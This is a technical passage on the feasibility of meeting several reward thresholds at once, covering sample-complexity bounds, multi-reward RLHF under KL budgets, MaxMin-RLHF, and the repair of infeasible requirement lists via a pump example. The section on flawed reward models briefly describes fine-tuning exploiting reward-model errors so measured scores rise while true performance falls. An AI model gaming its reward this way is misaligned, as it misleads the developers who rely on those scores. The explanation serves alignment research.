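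The safety buffer requires extra samples. An agent that meets the threshold exactly in its estimated environment may miss it in the real one, so it must aim higher by a margin Δ at least as large as the estimation error. Aiming higher can reduce the main reward, but we can bound the loss by taking the best policy that meets the original threshold and mixing in the safest policy with weight Δ/ζ. The safest policy exceeds the threshold by ζ, so the mixture exceeds it by at least Δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mixture loses at most Δ/ζ of the main reward. To keep the loss within ε, Δ can be at most εζ, so the estimation error can be at most εζ too. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this error, so it scales as 1/(ε²ζ²).

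If ζ is 0.05 and the agent may lose 0.1 of the main reward, it should aim about 0.005 above the threshold, and its estimates must be accurate to within about 0.005. Under relaxed feasibility, accuracy to within about 0.1 would be enough.

An agent that only needs an acceptable policy, with no further reward to maximise, doesn't need these extra queries. It can choose the policy with the largest estimated margin. If the largest true margin of any policy is ζ and every estimate is off by less than ζ/2, the chosen policy meets every threshold, because its estimated margin is above ζ/2 and its true margin is therefore above zero. The number of queries then grows with 1/ζ² rather than 1/(ε²ζ²). Vaswani and colleagues find the same rate for estimating ζ to within a factor of 2, which takes about SAH/ζ² queries.

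The strict bound is still consistent with this account if we treat the main reward as one more reward function, with its threshold set ε below the best return that the original constraint allows. Mixing the best policy with the safest one shows that the new list has a margin of at least εζ/(1 + ζ), which is close to εζ when ζ is small. In the worst case the margin is no larger than about that, so requiring both near-optimal reward and zero violation can create a list with a very small margin, which takes a lot of data to resolve.

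The same gap appears without a simulator. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), the agent must collect its data by playing episodes, and it needs about SAH³/ε² of them under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. Both errors and ζ are totals over an episode, so in per-step units these become SAH/ε² and SAH/(ε²ζ²) episodes. "Zero violation" here describes the policy returned at the end. Liu and colleagues separately limit the total violation during learning, but safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in that total, so the limit offers little protection if one unsafe episode could wreck the robot.

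Long-run averages have no discount factor, so other quantities replace the effective horizon. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) use B, which limits the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting, and H, which limits how much the starting state can matter after that. The bounds are SA(B + H)/ε² and, for the strict case, SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²), which again differ by a factor of 1/ζ². Both depend on an assumption about how much future returns can vary. The full matching lower bound for the strict case applies only to algorithms that sample all state-action pairs equally.

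Most of these methods, including ApproPO, return a mixture of policies. Converting the mixture into a single randomised policy requires knowing the share of time that each component policy spends in each state. When the transitions are unknown, these shares must also be estimated, so the new policy needs to be checked separately.

### From a margin of 0.05 to a number of samples

Consider an environment with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.99, so the effective horizon is 100. Five reward functions have values between 0 and 1, their thresholds are fixed, and the true margin is 0.05. To be certain of a verdict, the error in the estimated margin should be no more than half of this, or 0.025. The formula for the whole reward hull gives

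SAH · min(S, log(em)) / ε² = 10 × 5 × 100 × 2.6 / 0.025² ≈ 21 million

simulator queries, or about 420,000 for each state-action pair. At 1,000 queries per second, that takes about six hours. This figure leaves out all constants and the logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε, so it is an estimate of scale and not a guarantee. In Wang's theorem the constant alone is 2²⁰, or about a million, although constants in such proofs are often much larger than practice requires. The formula is more useful for comparing problems:

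| Change to the example | Queries, constants left out |
|---|---|
| None | 21 million |
| 50 reward functions instead of 5 | 39 million |
| Margin of 0.025 instead of 0.05 | 84 million |
| 100 states instead of 10 | 209 million |
| γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99 | 209 million |

Testing ten times as many reward functions takes less than twice as much data, while halving the margin takes four times as much. A designer may therefore save more data by lowering the thresholds slightly than by removing reward functions from the list, unless the removed functions are the ones that keep the margin small.

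Checking one candidate policy takes much less data. The tester ends each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and records only the last step's rewards. The chance of stopping at a given step equals that step's weight in the discounted average, so the expected value of each recorded reward is exactly the policy's return under that reward function. For five reward functions, about 4,200 runs put all five averages within 0.025 of the true returns with 95% confidence. At an average of 100 steps per run, that is about 420,000 steps, with all constants included. If the policy exceeds every threshold by at least 0.05, this check will confirm that it is acceptable. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, but the runs must not have been used to choose the policy. Proving infeasibility has no similar shortcut, because it requires ruling out every policy.

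## One language model under several reward models

The previous tests assumed exact reward functions and an environment known only through data. In training a language model, the environment is simple, but the reward functions are learned. A language model is a neural network that generates text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the language model to raise its responses' scores. Developers may have several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, or one for each group of users. They need to know whether one language model can meet a threshold under all of them.

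Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each prompt as a state and each complete response as an action, so each run has one step. The return under a reward model is therefore the average score it assigns, and discounting has no effect.

The thresholds need more care. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is

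exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Comparisons depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect them. A required return of 0.7 therefore means little without a fixed zero point, which could be set by making the original model's average score 0. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) computes its threshold from learned scores on the training data and keeps it fixed for the test.

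### A limit on divergence

Training on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the language model as it was before this stage. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

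averaged over prompts x. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, also write the limit as a constraint, with a budget that the divergence may not exceed. A budget suits the feasibility question better than a penalty, because a policy is either within it or not.

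A budget shrinks the set of achievable returns but keeps it convex, because the divergence of a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their divergences, so a mixture of policies within the budget is also within it. The set now has a curved boundary, so the linear programme becomes a convex programme, but certificates of infeasibility still work. Some policy also still has a relative return of at least 1/m under each of m reward functions, provided that the best and worst returns are those achievable within the budget. Deterministic policies may exceed the budget. If the reference model chooses among 1,000 responses with equal probability, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

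Example A illustrates the effect of a budget. Its three actions, with reward pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), now represent three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and the thresholds are (0.7, 0.4). The reference model's return is about 0.533 under both reward models, so it misses the first threshold.

The acceptable policy closest to the reference gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Its returns are exactly 0.7 and 0.4, and its divergence is

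0.4 log 1.2 + 0.1 log 0.3 + 0.5 log 1.5 ≈ 0.155 nats.

A budget of 0.16 is therefore feasible, but 0.15 is not. The policy with the largest margin in the earlier test, which took action 1 with probability 0.3 and action 3 otherwise, has a divergence of about 0.488, partly because it never takes action 2, which the reference model takes a third of the time.

We need the form of the closest acceptable policy to see why no other is closer. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives it for a single threshold. The policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(λr), for a suitable multiplier λ, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two thresholds, the factor becomes exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂). In example A, the multipliers are about 5.3 and 3.9.

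The multipliers also provide a certificate. For any λ₁ and λ₂ that are not negative, the divergence of every acceptable policy is at least

λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ − log E_ref[ exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂) ],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. This holds because a policy's divergence from the reference, minus the same expression with the policy's own returns in place of the thresholds, equals its divergence from the rescaled policy, which can't be negative. With 5.3 and 3.9, the expression is 5.27 − 5.115 = 0.155, so a budget of 0.15 is too small. Anyone can check this without searching through policies.

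*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses such multipliers to measure how sensitive a solution is to each threshold. A multiplier of zero means that the solution more than meets that threshold. Raising both thresholds by a small amount raises the required divergence by about nine times that amount, and the ratio grows with larger increases. For example, thresholds of (0.71, 0.41) require 0.275 nats instead of 0.155. A divergence budget that is ample for one set of thresholds may therefore be far too small for a slightly stricter set.

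The multipliers are relatively easy to find. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) considers the related problem of maximising one reward subject to thresholds on others. It proves that the function to minimise is convex in the multipliers, so a developer can find them first and then fine-tune once on a single combined reward.

Shi and colleagues avoid even that last round of training by fine-tuning one model per reward and combining the models as they generate text. If model i is the reference rescaled by exp(rᵢ/β), where β is the strength of the divergence penalty, then raising each model's probabilities to a power wᵢ and multiplying the results gives the reference rescaled by exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β). This is the best policy for the weighted reward. In example A, two models tuned with β ≈ 0.11 and combined with powers of about 0.58 and 0.42 give the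 closest acceptable policy. Choosing between the same two models at random would fail, because each has a total return of only about 1.0 and the thresholds add up to 1.1.

The calculation is exact for whole responses, but a practical system has to approximate it because it picks one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In tests on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and three equally weighted rewards, Shi and colleagues' method scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining on the weighted reward still did better at balancing harmlessness and humour.

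### A single reward model for several groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when users disagree but the developer trains a single reward model on all their comparisons. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. Given two responses, 90% of the majority prefer the first, but only 10% of the minority do. In the pooled data, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% prefer the first. A reward model fitted to this data predicts 74% for everyone, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority, and it ranks the two responses in the wrong order for the minority.

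Their impossibility theorem turns this error into a loss for the fine-tuned model. The alignment gap of a group is the best penalised return under that group's true reward function, minus the penalised return of the model trained on the pooled reward. It is a form of regret that includes the divergence penalty. The theorem has the form

alignment gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and C depends on the features of the reward model and the strength of the penalty. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 for the pair of responses above. With more groups, ε measures how much further this group is from some other group than the remaining groups are, and the theorem applies only if this difference is positive. The guaranteed loss is therefore largest for a small group with unusual preferences. (The sketched proof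 squares the error in the reward model, which suggests that ε(1 − η) should be squared too. The bound would be weaker, but it would grow with the same two quantities.)

The theorem concerns a policy trained on one pooled reward model, so a single policy that serves both groups may still exist even if this training doesn't find it. In example A, suppose the first reward function belongs to 80% of users and the second to 20%, and pooling averages the rewards over all users. The three responses then score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. Without a divergence penalty, training favours the first response, which gives the minority a reward of 0. A policy that always chose the third response would give both groups 0.6 and meet a threshold of 0.5 for each.

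Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy still trains a single policy, but it uses a separate reward model for each group and maximises the lowest return of any group, minus the divergence penalty. If group membership is unknown, an algorithm alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting each group's reward model. Fine-tuning then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest current return and updates the language model on that group's reward. Apart from the penalty, this is the margin problem with all thresholds set to zero. It also depends on where each group's zero point is set, since adding 1 to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off.

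A first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Most users (80%) wanted positive reviews, and the rest wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were positive and short.

A larger experiment used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When the groups were the same size, the single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the fine-tuned model's answer over the original model's. Each of the three columns covers a different pair of groups, with the majority first where the sizes differ.

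| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, one reward model per group | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 57.8%, 44.0% | 55.6%, 51.7% | 55.6%, 48.9% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Suppose a model is acceptable if both groups prefer it to the original more than half the time. The max-min models pass for all three pairs, and so do the models trained on one reward model with equal groups. With a threshold of 54%, only the max-min models pass for every pair. That difference is weak evidence, because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points. The minority's loss under a 10:1 split is more convincing, since it is at least ten points for each pair. The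 table has no models tuned for one group alone, so we can't tell from it how much each group gives up by sharing a model.

### Fine-tuning experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods put thresholds directly into the training problem. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) maximises a reward while keeping a cost below a threshold, and trains on a public set of safety comparisons. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several minimum returns alongside a main objective. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies thresholds to secondary rewards while the model generates text. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* reports how far the average score falls short of its threshold, but its policy only chooses between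 two given responses, with reference probabilities taken from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. This tests the optimisation method but gives little evidence of what a freely generating model can achieve.

Some methods produce a different policy for each list of preferences rather than one policy for all of them. *One Model for All* (2026), for example, trains a language model that takes the list as an additional input. The model has a single set of parameters, but its policy changes with the list.

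Lu and Jiang compare models trained on one reward with a model trained on all of them, a comparison missing from the Tulu experiment. They trained small models to solve math problems using rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each between 0 and 1. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, averaged over three runs.

| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 |
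| Clarity only | 0.134 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 |
| All three, fixed weights | 0.359 |

Accuracy was thus about 0.18 lower after training on all three rewards than after training on accuracy alone. Much of that gap appeared late in training. Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy was similar under the two setups, at 0.47 and 0.51. It then fell by 0.141 from its peak under joint training, but by only 0.059 when it was the sole reward.

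Lu and Jiang set no thresholds in advance, but we can apply some to their averages. COVER, their own method, raises a reward's weight when that reward is too weakly related to the direction of training. In its strongest setting it reached an accuracy of 0.435 and a conciseness of 0.859, compared with 0.358 and 0.959 for fixed weights. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.85, COVER's model is acceptable and the other isn't. With thresholds of 0.39 and 0.9, each model misses one. But a system that picked one of the two at random for each prompt would average about 0.397 and 0.909, and so meet both. Testing trained models one at a time can therefore miss an acceptable policy that the developer already has the parts for. (The accuracies varied by about 0.04 between runs, so these verdicts would be uncertain in practice.)

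A reward's average can fall while the weighted sum rises because training makes responses with high weighted scores more likely, and those responses may tend to score low under that reward. Lu and Jiang show that a small training step changes a reward's average in proportion to its covariance with the weighted score. In example A, with a uniform reference and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the covariance is about 0.10 for the first reward and −0.10 for the second, so training initially raises the first return and lowers the second. With equal weights, both covariances are about 0.002, so both returns rise very slowly.

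The covariance explains only some of the experimental results. In a test of instruction following, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended 0.04 below its starting value, while the model got better at obeying constraints. But accuracy on the math problems also fell from its peak, even though its covariance was rarely negative. The law describes one small training step, and a long run can go wrong in other ways.

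The outcome depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang define interference as one objective falling clearly below its peak while another improves. They found it in 19 of 30 main runs on the mathematical problems, and 18 of those 19 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of ten methods improved all three rewards together, and COVER reached an accuracy of 0.65. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they can't be inherently incompatible. The results may differ because the weaker models gave good responses too little probability at the start. A policy that favours such responses is then further from the reference, and training is less likely to discover them.

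The problem also occurred in larger models. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 0.67 to 0.51 under a method that adjusts the weights during training, but Qwen3-8B-Base improved on all three rewards. In a summarisation task, the share of the content covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and COVER did not prevent this. Requiring coverage of at least 0.2 would have ruled out the final model, whatever its weighted score.

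As with ApproPO, none of these failures proves that a reward set is infeasible. Lu and Jiang stress that the weighted return is far from concave in the parameters of the neural network that sets the response probabilities, so training can stop at a policy much worse than the best one.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

A different kind of impossibility result concerns the number of objectives. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi asks how long people and AI systems need to coordinate on what people want. The 2026 version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the answer as a minimum number of bits.

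In the model there are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every state of the world. All agents share these functions, but they have different beliefs and different private information about which state is the true one. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with high probability. Nayebi proves that for some functions and beliefs, every method of communication needs at least about

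M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, up to a constant factor. For 10 objectives, 3 agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 600 bits before the constant, and twice as many objectives need twice as many bits. The agents can always reach agreement eventually, and Nayebi gives an upper limit on the number of messages.

These bounds measure how much the agents must communicate, not whether an acceptable policy exists. The agents never choose a policy, and they have no conflicting interests, since every function is common to all of them. If one action has a reward of 1 under all M reward functions in every state, it is acceptable under any thresholds up to 1, and an agent can take it without learning anyone's beliefs about the state. The pump's farmers and neighbours may know each other's reward functions perfectly and have nothing left to communicate, but no policy gives both groups a relative return above one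 half.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. Since the bound grows only in proportion to M, the intractability depends on M being enormous, for instance one objective for every state in a very large world. In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary for a general audience, a reader objects that a language model may already have received most of the necessary bits in its initial training on text. Thirty trillion tokens carry roughly 10¹⁵ bits. Nayebi replies that the bound applies at whatever stage the model acquires the bits, and the reader answers that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. Both can be right, because the bound concerns only the number of bits, regardless of how hard they are to acquire.

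The communication result does matter for an earlier step, getting the reward functions right before anyone tests them. Nayebi also shows that agents who learn about each other by sampling may need about 1/ν samples to detect a difference of size ν between their beliefs. If two people disagree only about a case that comes up once in a million samples, the ten thousand comparisons used to train a reward model will probably not include that case.

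### When reward models are wrong

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every response and still make an infeasible list look feasible. No policy meets the thresholds (0.7, 0.5) in example A. Suppose we add a fourth response that is worthless under both true reward functions, but both reward models mistakenly give it a score of 1. The reference model produces this response once in a thousand times, and otherwise produces the other three equally often. The average error on its responses is then only 0.001 under each reward, so both reward models would look almost perfect in an ordinary test.

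The policy that gives the four responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 has learned returns of 0.7 and 0.5, exactly the thresholds. Its true returns are 0.6 and 0.4. Its divergence from the reference is about 0.51 nats. With a budget of 0.52 nats, a test based on the learned scores would classify the list as feasible and return a policy whose true returns miss both thresholds by 0.1.

If all errors are at most ρ, a policy that clears every learned threshold by ρ also meets the true ones, by the distance argument used for reward ranges. But people compare only a small sample of responses, so the errors could be larger on kinds of responses that are rare in the sample. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it raises the probability of any response that scores well, even by mistake. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes that a large language model can quickly find such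 responses, so that its measured performance rises while its true performance falls.

The divergence budget limits the damage. A policy within 0.16 nats can give the flawed response a probability of at most about 5%, and no policy within 0.51 nats makes the list look feasible. A small budget therefore protects against errors on responses that are rare under the reference model, but it gives little protection against errors on common responses, such as those of the pooled reward model that was wrong about 58% of the minority's choices. A small budget also excludes acceptable policies that are further from the reference model, and raising it to include them weakens the protection against errors.

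Good learned scores after fine-tuning are not evidence against such errors. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that, in its own results, a shift of probability towards high-scoring responses shows that the update works, not that the reward model is accurate. New judgments of the fine-tuned model's responses, from people whose answers were not used to build the reward models, are much more informative. In the example, 100 responses from the fine-tuned model would include about ten flawed ones, while 100 from the reference model would probably include none.

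## What to do when no acceptable policy exists

If no policy meets every threshold, the designer has to lower some thresholds, drop some reward functions, or prepare several policies instead of one. The cost of each change falls on different people, so the first step is to find out which reward functions conflict. (If some randomised policy is acceptable and only a ban on randomising stands in the way, lifting the ban is cheaper than any of these changes.)

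The example in this section is a pump with one state and three actions. In each period it runs, rests or flushes its filter. Four parties have requirements, stated in euros per period.

| Party | Reward | Threshold | Policies that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 10 for running | 8 | run at least 80% of the time |
| Neighbours | −2 for running | −1 | run at most 50% |
| Maintenance crew | 1 for flushing | 0.3 | flush at least 30% |
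| Power company | 1 for resting | 0.1 | rest at least 10% |

### Locating the conflict

The linear programme gives this list a margin of −0.5. The certificate puts a weight of 1/6 on the farmers, 5/6 on the neighbours and 0 on the other two. With these weights, the reward for running is 0, so every policy has a weighted return of 0, while the weighted threshold is 0.5. The zero weights on the crew and the power company mean that the farmers and neighbours conflict whatever the other two want. Baier and colleagues show how to modify an algorithm that solves one weighted problem at a time so that it returns such weights along with its answer.

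The next step is to reduce the list to an infeasible sublist that becomes feasible when any one member is removed. Optimisation researchers call this an irreducible infeasible subsystem. Other conflicts in the list may have fewer members. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) lists the usual ways to find such a subsystem. The simplest is the deletion filter, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks. It goes through the constraints once, leaving out each in turn and testing the rest. If the rest are feasible, the constraint goes back in. Otherwise, it stays out permanently.

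For the pump, the filter first removes the farmers. This makes the list feasible, so it puts them back. Removing the neighbours leaves the list infeasible, because running 80%, flushing 30% and resting 10% add up to 120%, so the neighbours stay out. The filter then puts the crew back and leaves the power company out, which leaves a conflict between the farmers and the crew. Going through the parties in the opposite order leaves the farmers and the neighbours instead. Each pass finds one conflict, and which one it finds depends on the order in which the parties are removed.

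The reward functions with positive weights in a certificate don't always form a smallest sublist. Suppose three reward functions each give 1 for a different one of three actions and 0 for the other two, and all three thresholds are 0.6. The certificate with the largest gap weights them equally, but any two of them already conflict, so the filter removes one. By Helly's theorem, a smallest sublist has at most k + 1 members when there are k features.

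Solvers offer this as a standard function. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), a release report for the solver SCIP, describes a new finder that deletes constraints or adds them one at a time. Such a tool needs care with decision processes because it searches all the constraints and bounds, including those that describe the environment. In the example with three thresholds of 0.6, it could discard the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Two actions could then have a probability of 0.6 each and the third −0.2, so all three thresholds would appear necessary for the conflict. SCIP has an option that leaves the bounds alone, but the flow constraints need the same protection. A short loop that removes only thresholds avoids the problem and requires solving n linear programmes for n reward functions.

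There may be more than one conflict. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that a repair by deletion has to remove at least one member of every irreducible conflict, and that the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the list. Parker's method avoids listing them all in advance. It finds one conflict, computes the fewest deletions that break all the conflicts found so far, and tests what remains, repeating until the remainder is feasible. For the pump, the method might first drop the neighbours. The rest is still infeasible, and testing it reveals the conflict between the farmers and the crew. Dropping only the farmers breaks both conflicts, and the remaining three parties are compatible. No smaller repair exists, since every repair must break the conflicts already found.

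### Lowering the thresholds

Lowering thresholds keeps every party on the list. It suits thresholds that began as aspirations or rough estimates, but legal or safety limits should stay fixed while the other thresholds are lowered. If the neighbours' limit were a noise regulation, the farmers would have to accept 5 euros instead of 8.

When both sides can give way, the rule for dividing the loss matters a lot. The table applies six rules to the farmers and neighbours only. A party's loss is how far its return falls below its original threshold.

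| Rule | Time running | Farmers' loss | Neighbours' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | 80% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Smallest sum of squared cuts | 79% | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Equal cuts in euros | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal cuts as a share of each range | 65% | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Equal cuts in rank | 62% | 1.81 | 0.24 |
| Same final rank for both | 29% | 5.07 | none (0.41 above threshold) |

The first rule corresponds to a common automatic repair, which adds a slack variable to each constraint and penalises the total slack. Here it puts the entire loss on the neighbours, because a one-euro cut closes 5/6 of a euro of the certificate's gap if it comes from them, but only 1/6 if it comes from the farmers. The squared penalty shifts only a little of the loss to the farmers. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the general rule for training problems with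 several constraints. If a cut of u carries a penalty of βu²/2, the best cut is the constraint's multiplier divided by β. For the pump, the farmers' and neighbours' cuts are therefore in the same ratio as their weights in the certificate, one to five.

Equal cuts in euros look fair, but the neighbours' return can vary by only 2 euros and the farmers' by 10. The neighbours therefore lose a quarter of their range and the farmers a twentieth. Anyone whose rewards come in small units bears most of the burden under this rule, so it makes sense only if the units are real and comparable. Equal shares of the range take 15% from each side, which costs the farmers five times as much money. (Cutting every threshold by the same percentage of itself is not a substitute. A percentage of −1 depends on where the zero point happens to be.)

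Using rank shifts more of the burden to the farmers because there is a third action. A policy drawn at random from the polytope runs the pump only a third of the time on average. Few policies run it as much as 80% of the time, so the farmers' threshold has a rank of 96%, while the neighbours' has a rank of only 25%. Lowering both ranks by 10.5 percentage points allows one policy to meet both thresholds. If flushing and resting counted as a single action, rank would match relative return and the pump would run 65% of the time.

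The last row drops the original thresholds and gives both parties the highest rank they can share, as the max-quantile rule of Alamdari and colleagues does. The neighbours get more than they required, and the farmers lose most of what they wanted. This may be right if nobody had good reasons for the thresholds, but it is too drastic a way to repair a list.

Only the last of these settlements leaves enough time for the other two parties. At 75%, the crew can't get the 30% of the time it needs for flushing. At 65%, it can, but not if the power company also gets its 10%. The two smaller conflicts had hidden this three-way one. The designer therefore has to test the whole list again after every repair, or include all four parties in the cuts from the start. An equal cut of 15% of each range makes the full list feasible, but it takes more than necessary from the crew and the power company. If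 the farmers' and neighbours' new thresholds stay fixed, solving a second linear programme shows that the other two need to give up only 2.5% of their ranges.

If the agent also has a main reward to maximise, it can make sense to lower thresholds further than feasibility requires. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses a method from Hounie and colleagues that relaxes limits on forecasting errors until the gain in the main objective from a little more relaxation equals the added penalty for it. The designer has to set this penalty, which means judging whose threshold matters most.

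Any rule based on stated thresholds also rewards exaggeration. Under equal shares of the range, farmers who claimed to need 9 euros instead of 8 would get 7 instead of 6.5. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that people can manipulate any reasonable voting rule by misreporting their preferences, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for choosing policies. They expect manipulation to be harder when a program infers the rewards from behaviour, because a party would have to act against its own interests to mislead the program.

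### Dropping reward functions

Sometimes a policy gains little by almost meeting a threshold, as when a delivery service narrowly misses its promise of next-day arrival. It can then be better to satisfy as many parties as possible and drop the thresholds of the rest. Alamdari and colleagues take this idea from approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In their version, the candidates are all the policies in the occupancy polytope. A party approves every policy that it ranks at α or higher, so with α = 0.9 it approves the policies that beat at least 90% of all others.

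To find the winner, they first compute the return θᵢ that corresponds to rank α for each party i, with returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then solve a mixed-integer programme with one yes-or-no unknown aᵢ per party: maximise Σ aᵢ subject to the flow constraints and

aᵢ · θᵢ ≤ J(π, rᵢ) for every party i.

The policy must reach the party's threshold if aᵢ is 1, but if aᵢ is 0, the inequality only requires a return of at least 0, which every policy has. The same programme works for any other kind of threshold after rescaling. It needs far fewer yes-or-no unknowns than the search for deterministic policies, which has one per state-action pair.

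For the pump, the programme satisfies the neighbours, the crew and the power company, and drops the farmers. This is the largest group, but it excludes the people the pump was built for. A designer can give the parties different weights in the sum. If the farmers count three times as much as anyone else, the winning group is the farmers and the power company. A designer can also drop the farmers' threshold but still use their reward function to choose among the policies acceptable to the other three parties. One of these policies runs the pump 50% of the time and gives the farmers 5 euros, while another never runs it. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues chose the policy with the highest sum of returns from those that satisfied the winning group. If the pump's returns are measured in euros, this rule selects the policy that runs it 50% of the time.

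How hard it is to find the largest group that one policy can satisfy depends on α. When α is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the guarantee on rank ensures that some policy satisfies everyone. At α = 1, where parties approve only their own optimal policies, Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding the largest group is hard even approximately. They start from a network and create one party for each node and one state for each link. In each state, the agent chooses one end of the link, and each party gets a reward only when the agent chooses its own node. No policy can fully satisfy two linked parties, so a group that one policy fully satisfies is a set of nodes with no links between them. Finding the largest such set is a well-known hard problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a group much larger than 1/√n of the best size for n parties, which is one hundredth of the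 best size for 10,000 parties.

The problem is also NP-hard for every α above 7/8. The proof again uses one yes-or-no decision per state. Each clause can be satisfied by three pairs of answers to two of these decisions, and each pair has a party that is rewarded for those answers. A party's reward function adds up the probabilities of its two answers, and a sum of 1.5 out of 2 has a rank of exactly 7/8. When α is higher than that, a party approves only if both of its answers have a probability above one half, so rounding every probability to 0 or 1 gives answers that satisfy the clause. The three parties for a clause require different answers, so at most one of them can approve, and the number of approvals equals the number of satisfied clauses. Maximising that number is NP-hard. Neither proof covers α between 1/e and 7/8.

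The problem is easier when there are few features. With three, the thresholds of 100 parties divide the space of feature averages into at most 166,751 regions, and a computer can check them all. With ten, there could be more than 10¹³. *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems* (2022) reports a result by Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote that makes it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid a running time whose exponent grows with the number of dimensions, even when the group sought is small. For long lists of constraints, *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (2021) describes heuristics by Chinneck that remove one constraint at a time until the rest are feasible. These heuristics use only linear programmes, but may remove more constraints than necessary.

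### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared approval voting with other rules in a simulation of five warehouses, modelled on food inspection and pest control. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, which gives 243 states. At each step, an inspector can monitor at most one warehouse, which returns it to normal. An unmonitored warehouse moves to the next worse stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each party cares about certain warehouses and has its own scale of penalties for incidents. Every party also receives a small penalty for monitoring.

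In one scenario, five parties each cared about one warehouse, and in the other, ten parties cared about random subsets of the warehouses. The table gives averages over ten random instances. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the parties' relative returns, so higher is better.

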